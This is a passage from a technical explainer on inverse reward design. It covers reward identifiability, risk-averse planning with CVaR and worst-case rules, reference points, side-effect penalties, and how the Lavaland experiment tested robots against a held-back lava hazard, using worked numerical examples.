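Adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature totals of every route in training changes neither version of the posterior, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. The agent's behaviour stays the same because every route's reward changes by the same amount. The numerator of the likelihood and every term of Z̃(w) gain a factor exp(β w · φ₀), which cancels. In the second approximation, the integral gains a factor exp(w · φ₀), and raising it to the power β gives the same factor as in the numerator, so it cancels there too.

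The grass calculation could leave out the target for this reason. Both routes reach it, so giving it a value of +10 would raise A and B equally and leave the posterior unchanged. If the robot used the numerator alone, it would always prefer candidates with a larger target value, because they raise the reward of every route. The normalising constant cancels any increase that all routes share.

The amount added has to be the same for every route. Adding 1 for each cell, for instance, would raise route A's reward by 6 and route B's by only 4, which could change the posterior.

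The invariance also means that the inferred rewards lack a common zero. A candidate that gives 10 for reaching the target and one that gives 1,000 can describe the same preferences between the routes on the training map, and the robot may sample either. The robot can still compare two routes under one candidate reward, but a cautious planner compares values across candidates, so it needs a reference point at which they all agree.

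### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

IRD learns about the true reward only through behaviour in training, and different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Researchers have studied this problem, called partial identifiability, at length in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which rewards a learner could confuse even with unlimited data.

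Which rewards the designer could have meant depends on the behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a demonstrator's reward leads to actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's long-run value). Under this model, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by some combination of two kinds of change.

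Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ(s) can be any number chosen for each state and γ is the discount factor. If γ = 1 and Φ is 5 for one cell and 0 for every other cell, the robot gains 5 points for entering that cell and loses 5 for leaving it, so passing through earns the same total reward as before.

The other kind of change, S′-redistribution, applies to actions with more than one possible outcome. Suppose a step on ice takes the robot left or right with equal probability. A reward of 0 for either outcome has the same expected value as +1,000 for left and −1,000 for right, so an observer can't tell from the robot's choices which rewards it was given.

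Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the behaviour took place, so a learner that recovers either reward can use it there safely. The ambiguity is larger if the learner instead assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. The learner can still recover the optimal policies, but except in the simplest environments it can't be sure how the other policies rank.

These guarantees don't hold in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all from those in training, a learner can't be sure that its reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. On slightly different ice, where the robot goes left 49% of the time and right 51%, the reward of 0 for both outcomes still gives an expected value of 0, but the other reward now gives −20. With larger rewards, an even smaller change in the ice would produce the same difference.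 Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor, unless the robot's actions have no effect on what happens next.

These are worst-case results for reward functions that can have a separate value for every transition. Alice's robot considers only a few terrain weights, which can't express a reward of +1,000 for slipping left unless the terrain on the left differs from the terrain on the right. Choosing a short list of features therefore removes much of this ambiguity, although it may also exclude the true reward. The ambiguity about lava remains even with linear features, because the lava weight is one of the numbers the robot is trying to learn.

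Skalse and Abate assume that the agent can reach every state, so their theorems don't directly cover a hazard that is absent from training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers this case. It proves that the trajectories of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determine the reward up to the two changes above and arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions the demonstrator can't reach, such as entering lava on a map without lava. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can change freely on events with probability zero under the observed behaviour.

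The 2022 paper also finds that if the demonstrator always behaves optimally, the reward in states she could reach but never visits can vary greatly, but not arbitrarily. For example, Alice's robot never drove over the grass on route B, but because it took a longer way round, the reward for grass can't be too high.

Evidence from more environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier work showing that a learner can recover a transferable reward from demonstrations in environments with sufficiently different dynamics. Since demonstrations are expensive, the method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks the ones that should reduce its uncertainty most. In the experiments, this substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed.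 But if none of the available environments contains lava, the lava weight stays at its prior.

### Knowing where the designer tested

IRD depends on an accurate record of the training environment. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Alice tested it on the small lava map and watched it take the short route. With β = 1 and equal priors on lava weights of 0 and −10, this false belief would give posterior odds of almost nine million to one that lava is harmless.

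Developers often have the record they need of the training environment. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a company that builds a warehouse full of imitation living rooms and hires roboticists to adjust a household robot's reward until the robot behaves well there. The warehouse is the training environment, and the company knows exactly what was in it. He also offered a looser interpretation, in which the environment is whatever situation the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward. This would apply to an employee who receives an instruction and has to guess what circumstances the boss was imagining. A robot in that position would have to infer the imagined environment as well as the reward, but the formula assumes it already knows the environment.

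The formula also ignores why the designer chose one environment over another. Hadfield-Menell noted that designers tend to pick test environments that communicate something they consider important about the objective. If Alice builds ten maps with lawns in awkward places, a human assistant would probably conclude, before looking at any reward function, that she cares about her lawns. The IRD robot would treat the maps as given and learn only from the proxy. It would therefore conclude nothing from the absence of lava, even though Alice might have left it out because she was sure the robot would never meet any.

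### A wrong model of the designer

β is the only parameter in the likelihood that describes Alice's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this error model is simple and doesn't allow for systematic bias. But the designers Booth and colleagues observed did make systematic mistakes. One of their rewards kept a hungry animal by the water when the food was far away. If its designer had tested that reward in such a layout and kept it, a robot whose model allowed only for random errors would have inferred that she wanted the animal to stay by the water.

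Skalse and Abate examine how much a learner can get wrong about a demonstrator before it infers the wrong reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly, because the mistake only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant. That is the only error it can tolerate if it needs the whole ranking. If it needs only the optimal policies, it can tolerate any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error.

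The tolerance for a wrong β only partly applies to the grass example, because the robot holds the dirt weight at −1 and so can't compensate by rescaling all the weights. As β rises from 0 to 1 to 5, the posterior probability of a grass weight of −2 rises from 0.33 to 0.40 to about 0.50. Any prior that favours weights of a particular size will limit the tolerance in a similar way.

Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight mistake in the assumed transition probabilities or the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. On the grass map, suppose a fence blocked route B during Alice's tests and nobody recorded it. The robot had to take route A, so the proxy is no evidence about grass, and each of the three weights should keep its probability of 1/3. A robot that doesn't know about the fence will give a weight of −1 a probability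 of 0.06.

They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward, but the proof relies on rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Giving the robot a better model of people could help. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is harder. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner with a bias towards simple explanations will always have some degenerate solutions available. For instance, a robot could explain Alice's choice of route A by supposing that she loves grass and reliably picks the worst reward, and her choice alone would not rule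 this out.

### Where a belief that lava is bad comes from

Even with a perfect record and a perfect model of Alice, the robot's belief about lava comes entirely from the prior. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the chance of a lava weight below −2 is 34%. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 2%. Tests on maps without lava can't show which prior is better, so somebody has to choose one, much as Alice had to choose the weights in her proxy.

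Choosing a prior is less demanding than writing a correct lava penalty, because a broad prior over all the weights can cover many kinds of terrain nobody thought of. But a prior centred on zero treats good and bad surprises as equally likely. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that as far as the robot could tell, the lava might be a magic carpet that would carry it to the gold. He called the normal prior in the original work lazy and said a better one would give more probability to catastrophic failures. Such a prior would have to be asymmetric, since heavier tails on both sides would make very good surprises more likely too.

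## Planning when the reward is uncertain

A robot can be very unsure about the reward for lava and still drive into it. Suppose Alice's robot thinks a lava cell on the small lava map could be worth −10, 0 or +10, each with probability 1/3 (these weights are illustrative). The short route, with 4 dirt cells, 2 lava cells and the target, is then worth −14, 6 or 26. The detour has no lava, so it is worth 2 in every case. The short route averages 6, so a robot that picks the route with the highest average reward takes it.

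### Why the average ignores the uncertainty

When the reward is linear, the average over candidate rewards simplifies:

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ).

A robot that maximises expected reward acts as if it had averaged the possible weights and then planned with the result as though it were certain. Here the average lava weight is 0, the same as in Alice's proxy, so the robot drives exactly as the literal agent does. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward discards the uncertainty that IRD computed. The robot would make the same choice if lava weights of −100, 0 and +100 were equally likely, because their average is also 0.

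Averaging would keep the robot out if the average weight were below −2, which requires the probability of −10 to exceed that of +10 by more than 0.2. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for −10, 0 and +10, the average weight is −3, the short route is worth 0 and the robot takes the detour. The asymmetric prior that Hadfield-Menell recommended could therefore produce some caution without a special planning rule.

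Cautious planning gives up some average reward to protect against the worse candidates. Averaging is reasonable if the three equal probabilities are accurate and Alice runs the robot on many such maps, because the short route would then earn her 4 points more per map than the detour. But those probabilities come only from the prior, and a robot that burns on its first map can't collect the 26 points on a later one.

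### Worst-case planning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple form of caution. The robot draws weights w₁, …, w_N from its posterior and chooses the route whose lowest score is highest:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ).

If the sample includes all three lava weights, the short route's worst score is −14 and the detour's is 2, so the robot takes the detour.

The robot can also take the minimum separately at each step, where sₜ is the cell it occupies at step t:

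choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

Each lava cell then counts as −10, and the totals are again −14 and 2. The two versions agree because the map has only one unknown terrain, so the same weight is worst in every lava cell. With two unknown terrains, they can differ. Suppose a route crosses one red cell and one orange cell, and the robot has two candidate reward functions: one gives −10 for red and 0 for orange, and the other gives the reverse. The two cells total −10 under either candidate, so the worst case over the whole route is −10. Taking the minimum per step gives −20, because it counts both cells as −10, which neither candidate does.

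The per-step version is more conservative but easier to compute, because it gives each cell one fixed, pessimistic value that an ordinary planner can use. A whole-route planner can't work cell by cell, because the worst candidate depends on the entire route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming for the whole-route version.

### Adjusting the amount of caution

Worst-case planning ignores how likely the worst candidate is. Even if the robot thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that lava had a weight of −10, it would still take the detour as long as one of its samples had that weight. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this makes robots too cautious. A robot might, for example, completely avoid a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They say the right amount of caution depends on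 the application. In their examples, a self-driving car should slow down or change lanes when it meets an unfamiliar object in the road, but a robot vacuum cleaner can carry on when it meets an unfamiliar floor pattern.

One adjustable rule subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from the average:

E[w · φ(ξ)] − k × SD[w · φ(ξ)].

The short route's standard deviation is about 16.3, and the detour's is 0. The robot takes the detour when 6 − 16.3k is less than 2, which happens when k is above about 0.245. However, this rule penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. Suppose lava could only be worth 0 or +10, with equal probability. The short route is then worth 6 or 26, and both are better than the detour's 2. Its average is 16 and its standard deviation is 10, so with k = 2 it scores −4, and the robot still takes the detour.

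Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem because it depends only on the bad end of the distribution. It is the average over the worst fraction q of the probability. When q is 1, it equals the ordinary average, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. For a finite set of candidates, Brown and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) × E[max(σ − X, 0)] },

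where X is the route's reward and σ is a cut-off that the planner chooses along with the route. Take the worst half of the short route's distribution, so q = 0.5. The best cut-off is 6, and the reward falls short of it by 20 with probability 1/3, so CVaR is 6 − 2 × 20/3, or about −7.3. Averaging by hand gives the same figure, because the worst half contains all of the probability on −14 and half of the probability on 6.

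| Rule | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 2 | Short route |
| Worst case, whole route | −14 | 2 | Detour |
| Worst case, per step | −14 | 2 | Detour |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −10.3 | 2 | Detour |
| CVaR, worst half | −7.3 | 2 | Detour |

With CVaR, the robot takes the detour for any q below 5/6, so even mild aversion to bad outcomes keeps it out of this lava. Brown and colleagues also let the designer mix the two criteria, with weight λ on the average and 1 − λ on CVaR. If q is 1/3 or less, the short route scores 6λ − 14(1 − λ) = 20λ − 14, which beats the detour only if λ is above 0.8.

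An older measure, value at risk, is the highest reward that a route will reach or exceed with a chosen probability. It doesn't reflect how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose lava is worth −100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The short route's value at risk at the 95% level is 6 and its average is 4, so a robot using either measure would drive through the lava. The route's CVaR over the worst 5% is −34. Value at risk is also harder to plan with. Brown and colleagues note that optimising it is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on every problem. They reduce CVaR to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

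The solution to that program can be a randomised policy, which may be riskier than its expected reward suggests. Suppose there are two short cuts, one over red ground and one over orange, and the robot knows that exactly one of them is lava. Each is worth 6 if harmless and −14 if not. Choosing between them by coin toss has an expected reward of −4 whichever one is lava, so a worst-case planner would prefer it to a safe detour worth −6. But on each run, the robot has a 50% chance of entering the lava.

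### Applying a risk measure at every step

A planner can also replace the per-step minimum with a milder measure. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts a risk measure over the posterior into the equation that defines the value of each state, so the agent allows for its uncertainty at every future step. Two other papers address POMDPs, problems in which an agent can't observe its state directly and has to plan with a belief about it. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies CVaR recursively at each step. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it only to the immediate cost of each action, because an action can have a low average cost even if there is a substantial chance that the agent is in a dangerous state. These methods could also apply to Alice's robot, which is uncertain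 about its reward rather than its location, because a planner can treat an unknown lava weight as a hidden part of the state.

Measuring risk at each step generally gives a more pessimistic answer than measuring it once for the whole route. Suppose a route crosses one cell of each of two unknown terrains, whose weights are independent and equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The worst third of each cell's distribution is −10, so the per-step total is −20. Over the whole route, the probability of −20 is only 1/9, so the worst third also includes totals of −10 and averages about −13.3.

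These papers write the level of caution in different ways. Brown and colleagues use α for 1 − q, so an α of 0.95 is very cautious. In the iterated-CVaR paper, an α of 1 means no caution and 0.95 means very little.

### How many samples the robot needs

In practice the robot usually has a finite sample from the posterior, and a worst-case planner protects it only against the candidates in that sample. If the robot draws three lava weights, the chance that none of them is −10 is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The worst case it finds for the short route is then at least 6, so it drives into the lava. With 10 draws, the chance of missing −10 falls to 1.7%.

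Missing the worst case is much more likely if the route crosses several unknown terrains. If a route crosses one cell of each of two independent terrains, the worst combination, with both weights at −10, has a probability of 1/9. A whole-route planner with 10 samples misses this combination with probability (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31%. A per-step planner needs only one sample with a weight of −10 for each terrain, and these can be different samples, so it fails only about 3.4% of the time. With five such terrains, the whole-route planner fails 96% of the time and the per-step planner 8.4%.

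Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is why the per-step version was much more robust in their comparison of planners. Even if the samples miss the worst combination, a sample in which only one terrain is bad may be enough to make the robot turn away. But the whole-route planner will tend to underestimate the danger of routes that cross several unknown terrains.

A different problem arises if the prior has no worst case. Under a normal prior for the lava weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the lowest of 10 samples averages about −7.7, and the lowest of 1,000 averages about −16. The robot becomes more cautious just because it draws more samples. CVaR doesn't have this problem. The worst 10% of this prior averages about −8.8, and more samples only make the estimate of that average more accurate.

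Estimating CVaR can still take many samples when q is small, since only five of 100 samples fall in the worst 5%. The error bounds for iterated CVaR therefore depend on the risk level. The bounds for CVaR of the immediate cost don't, so making the planner more cautious doesn't make those estimates less reliable.

### Choosing a zero point

Moving the zero point doesn't change which route an averaging robot takes, as long as the programmer adds the same amount to every route, but it can change which route a cautious robot takes. For example, a programmer might count lava relative to the short route, giving the short route 0 lava cells and the detour −2.

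| Lava weight | Short route, ordinary count | Detour, ordinary count | Short route, relative count | Detour, relative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 26 | 2 | 6 | −18 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −14 | 2 | 6 | −18 |

For each lava weight, the two routes differ by the same amount under both counts. With a weight of −10, for example, the detour is 16 points better. But the relative count moves all the uncertainty from the short route to the detour, so the cautious robot now picks the short route through the lava. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or using CVaR gives the same result.

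Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a choice between two actions. If the second has zero for all its features, a worst-case planner will choose it unless the first is better under every candidate reward function in the posterior. A feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so it is a poor basis for a decision. The posterior doesn't fix a zero for reward either, so the planner needs a reference point, a state or route whose value is set to zero under every candidate.

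One of the three options is to use the initial state as the reference point. If its features are all zero, staying put scores zero under every candidate, and a robot that is very unsure about its routes will try to stay where it is. This makes sense if the robot starts somewhere safe and can wait for help. On the small map, the robot starts on dirt, which has no lava, so the ordinary count applies and the robot takes the detour.

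Staying put is a bad default if the starting place is dangerous. Suppose someone switches the robot on in the middle of a lava field with five steps left. It can spend them all on lava or all on the dirt next to it, which scores −1 per step, and it considers only two possible weights for lava, −10 and 0. Measured relative to the starting cell, staying scores 0 under both weights, while leaving scores +45 if lava is harmful and −5 if it is harmless. A worst-case planner stays in the lava to avoid losing 5 points, even though leaving might save it 45. A car that stops in a fast lane whenever it is unsure could make a similar mistake.

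The reference point can instead be φ̃, the average feature totals that the proxy produced in training. The robot then defaults to driving as it did on Alice's maps. In the lava field, it would compare its options with five steps on dirt. Leaving scores 0 and staying scores −45 at worst, so it leaves. This reference point makes sense when the new environment is similar enough to the old one to have a familiar sort of route. It did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

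For robots that learn from demonstrations, Brown and colleagues suggest a related option, measuring a policy's reward relative to the demonstrator's. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a robot that does this can hedge by imitating the demonstrator where it is very unsure about the reward, and still outperform the demonstrator where it is confident which states are good or bad.

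The third reference point in the IRD appendix compares each route with all the others on the same map. For each candidate wᵢ, the robot subtracts

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ

from the route's reward. The result is the log of the probability that a maximum-entropy demonstrator with that reward would take the route, so a route does well only if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate. This can help when the robot has no safe default. In the lava field, staying scores about −45 at worst and leaving about −5, so the robot leaves.

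However, this method also counts a missed opportunity as a loss. On the small map, with +10 among the candidate values for lava, the short route's worst score is about −16. The detour's is about −24, because it misses a route worth 26 if lava is worth +10. The robot therefore drives through the lava. If the only candidates were −10 and 0, the detour's worst score would be about −4, and the robot would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference point to depend on the situation, so someone has to know enough about the new environment to choose one.

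### A grid with one unknown cell

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a planner avoiding something unfamiliar. The method learns a distribution over Q-values from demonstrations and uses it to derive a posterior over rewards. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

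In their small grid, the goal is in the top right corner. The learner knows the reward of nearly every cell almost exactly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the middle cell on the right-hand side, it has a normal prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.8. The learner sees one demonstration, which is consistent with either crossing the unknown cell or going round it. The researchers work out what the agent should do in the bottom right corner, where the direct way to the goal is up through the unknown cell.

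When the agent plans with the posterior mean, going up has a Q-value of 8.0 and going left, the way round, has 5.2, so it crosses the unknown cell. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of going up drops to 2.7, a fall of about 2.65 per standard deviation, so it goes round. If the drop is proportional to k, the number of standard deviations subtracted, the agent changes its route at a k of about 1.1. On the lava map it changes at 0.245, because the gap between the routes is smaller relative to the spread. The zero point causes no problem here, because the learner is almost certain about the other cells and the way round has nearly the same value under every candidate.

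### When the posterior is wrong

Bajgar and colleagues also compared average and cautious planning on 100 random grids of 64 cells. The learner was given five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so it had to guess about most of the map. The cautious policies maximised CVaR, the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100.

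Cautious planning, which used the CVaR instead of the average, made little difference with a slow sampling method that served as the reference for the true posterior. It raised the worst-10% return from 59.9 to 62.1, a difference within the margin of error, and the return under the true reward from 75.4 to 75.8. Caution mattered far more with AVRIL, an older approximation that was badly overconfident. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Planning with its average gave a true return of −22.2, worse than acting at random, while planning with its CVaR gave 36.7. Bajgar and colleagues write that caution lowered the mean return for all methods, but in their table it raises AVRIL's mean return over the reference posterior from 5.4 to 27.1.

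The best policy under the true reward scored −4.1 on the worst-10% measure because it did not avoid cells whose rewards were uncertain under the posterior. A cautious planner would have rejected this policy, so caution can also make the agent miss good routes.

Caution helped AVRIL, but it can't help with a hazard that the agent's beliefs rule out. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated car. A short route crosses three hazard cells and has a higher expected reward than the safe detour, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives on it. One version of the car estimates each cell's crash probability from a fixed set of past observations and minimises risk using CVaR. If the data contain no crash, its estimate is zero, so it has no risk to minimise and takes the short route. Another version considers every crash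 probability that is reasonably consistent with the data and plans for the worst of them, and it never crashed, however few observations it had.

If the three cells are equally dangerous, a 27% crash rate means a crash rate of about 10% per cell. With five observations of each cell, the chance of seeing no crash would be about 21%. This uncertainty is about how often a cell causes a crash, not about its reward, but Alice's literal agent has the same difficulty. If it applied CVaR to her proxy alone, each route would have only one possible value, so it would still drive through the lava.

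### Penalising change instead

Another way to protect things that the reward omits is to penalise the agent for changing its environment. This requires no posterior over rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This β is unrelated to the one that describes Alice's skill as a designer. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase, for instance, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

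A related method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of arbitrary reward functions and penalises any change, up or down, in how much of each reward the agent could obtain. This is a little like planning with several candidate rewards, except that the functions aren't chosen using evidence about what the designer wants.

Such penalties won't necessarily keep the robot out of lava. If driving over lava leaves the robot and the map intact, the robot can still reach every cell, so relative reachability without discounting gives no penalty. If lava destroys the robot, the penalty is large only if the robot can predict its own destruction. With vases, however, penalties have an advantage over reward uncertainty, because the reward needs no feature for vases. The agent's description of the world must still distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note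 that these methods don't directly apply where that description is inadequate.

The baseline raises much the same difficulty as the reference point in cautious planning. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating the sushi, which would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that step avoids both problems, provided that the agent predicts delayed effects. Even then, doing nothing can be a poor baseline. For a car, Krakovna and colleagues consider following the road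 a better one.

Because a penalty on change takes no account of what people want, it can also discourage improvements, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) observe of relative reachability in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. A robot with a posterior over rewards could leave a vase alone and still clear up broken glass, if it was confident that people dislike broken glass.

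## Testing with a hazard held back

Alice can't test her robot on a hazard she hasn't thought of, but a researcher can recreate her situation. The researcher picks a hazard, keeps it out of everything the designer works with, puts it into the test maps and counts how often the robot runs into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD this way in Lavaland, with lava as the hazard.

### The Lavaland experiment

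The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, so dirt and grass keep the 70:30 ratio of the training maps and the lava is the only change in the mix. The map generator favours layouts with matching neighbouring cells, so terrain comes in patches. It also penalises layouts that stray from the target percentages, so the test maps all have about the same amount of lava.

The experiment has four conditions:

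| Condition | What the robot measures in each cell | Where the proxy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A yes-or-no feature for each of dirt, grass, target and lava | Random draw |
| Reward hacking | Three yes-or-no features from each of two sensors, which disagree about lava | Random draw |
| Raw observations | 50 noisy readings | Linear function fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target |
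| Classifier | The same 50 readings | A value for each label: target +1, dirt +0.1, grass −0.2 |

Each condition compares a literal robot with two IRD robots that plan for the worst case. One IRD robot approximates the normalising constant by sampling proxies, and the other does so by summing over trajectories. The score is the fraction of runs in which the robot touches lava.

A robot that ignored lava would still often avoid it by chance. If 5% of cells were lava, scattered at random, a route of ten cells would touch some with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The figure is lower if the lava is in patches, because the same amount of lava lies across fewer routes. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without the literal robot's score for comparison.

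### What the robots did

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report their results in bar charts, without giving rates in the text. In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot, and the researchers describe the avoidance as reliable. With raw observations, the results were about the same, although the robot had no lava feature. With the classifier, all the robots did much worse. The chart scale goes up to 0.8 for the raw-observation and classifier conditions, compared with 0.4 for the other two, which gives a rough idea of the difference.

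The precision of these results is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state how many runs each bar covers. A reviewer of the draft asked what the error bars showed, according to the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, but the final text still doesn't explain them.

With raw observations, the robot can avoid lava without having a feature for it, because its candidate rewards are weights on readings, and lava produces readings too. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose there are only three readings. Dirt reads (1, 0, 0), grass reads (0, 1, 0) and lava reads (1, 0, 2). From training, the robot learns that the weight on the first reading is about −1 and the weight on the second is about −2, but the third reading is always zero in training, so its weight could be −5, 0 or +5. Dirt is worth −1 under every candidate, while lava is worth −11, −1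 or +9. A worst-case planner counts lava as −11 and goes around it.

With 50 readings, there is much more room for this kind of disagreement. The average values of dirt, grass and target fix at most three combinations of the 50 weights, so the weights can vary in at least 47 dimensions without changing those averages. Noise in the readings gives the robot some evidence about these dimensions. Unless lava's average readings are a linear combination of the other three terrains' average readings, some of the remaining variation will affect lava's value.

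### Why the classifier made the task harder

The literal robot did worse with a classifier because a single lava cell misread as a target could attract it. The IRD robots' problem was instead that their candidate rewards were linear in the raw readings, while the proxy reward was based on labels, which are not a linear function of those readings.

For example, suppose the only reading is 1 for dirt, 2 for a target and 3 for grass. A classifier can separate the three, so Alice can make the target the most valuable. A linear function of the reading can't do this, because its value at 2 is always halfway between its values at 1 and 3. With 50 readings, a linear function can usually match the average value of each terrain, but it still can't copy the classifier exactly, because noise in the readings gives each dirt cell a slightly different linear reward, while every cell the classifier labels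 as dirt gets +0.1.

The robot therefore has to find linear rewards that lead to the same driving as the proxy, and also work out how much those rewards differ in how they score lava. Finding them is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the readings, because the proxy is then one of those rewards. Unfortunately, the classifier condition, which is closest to Alice's story, lacks this advantage.

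### Choosing a planner without seeing the hazard

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared six planners in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. Each planner combined one of two ways of taking the worst case, per step or over the whole route, with one of three reference points. The choice between per-step and whole-route minimums made the biggest difference. After the comparison, they settled on the per-step minimum and the training reference point.

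Both choices may well be sensible, but the researchers made them based on which planner avoided lava. The side-effect and reward-hacking results in the main experiment therefore come from a planner they had selected on the same kind of test, whereas Alice would have to choose her planner without knowing the hazard. This objection applies less to the raw-observation and classifier results, because those conditions were not part of the comparison, although the hazard was still lava.

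The test exposed a fault in Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at risk-averse planning, which he said on AXRP "totally failed" and took him a long time to understand. The sampled rewards had no common zero point, so each included an arbitrary constant, and these constants often determined which reward counted as the worst.

Suppose the robot on the small lava map has two candidate reward functions, one with a lava weight of −10 and the other with +10, and the sampler has subtracted 50 from every route's total reward under the second.

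| Candidate | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lava weight −10 | −14 | 2 |
| Lava weight +10, constant −50 | 26 − 50 = −24 | 2 − 50 = −48 |
| Worst case | −24 | −48 |

The robot drives through the lava because the more optimistic candidate happens to have the lower constant. If dirt replaced the lava, the short route would be worth 4 or −46, depending on the candidate, and the detour 2 or −48, so the robot would correctly take the short route. Testing on familiar terrain would not have revealed the fault. Giving the candidates a common reference point fixes it, but somebody first has to see the robot fail on unfamiliar terrain.

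A researcher can get this benefit without spoiling the final test by holding back two sets of hazards. She can use one set to find faults and choose settings, then freeze the planner and run it once on the other.

### What counting lava contact leaves out

A robot can get a perfect Lavaland score by never leaving a safe starting cell or by taking an enormous detour around the lava. If the detour on the small map had 30 dirt cells instead of 8, it would be worth 10 − 30 = −20, compared with −14 for the route through the lava. The lava route would then be the better choice, but avoiding it would still be scored as a success.

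The score also doesn't measure how well a robot handles unfamiliar terrain that is harmless or useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Regret includes the reward a robot loses by avoiding such terrain. The table below gives the regret of three robots on the original small map, where the two unfamiliar cells on the short route could each be worth −10, 0 or +10 and staying put is worth 0.

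| Robot | Harmful, −10 | Harmless, 0 | Beneficial, +10 | Enters unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, takes the short route | 16 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Cautious, takes the detour | 0 | 4 | 24 | Never |
| Stays put | 2 | 6 | 26 | Never |

Counting contact can't distinguish the cautious robot from the one that stays put. It can also make caution look better than it is. If harmless and beneficial terrain are equally common, the cautious robot has lower average regret than the literal one only when more than about 47% of unfamiliar terrain is harmful. That threshold depends on the illustrative numbers, but a test in which all the unfamiliar terrain is lava will favour caution regardless. A better test would hold back benefits as well as hazards and report lost reward for each.

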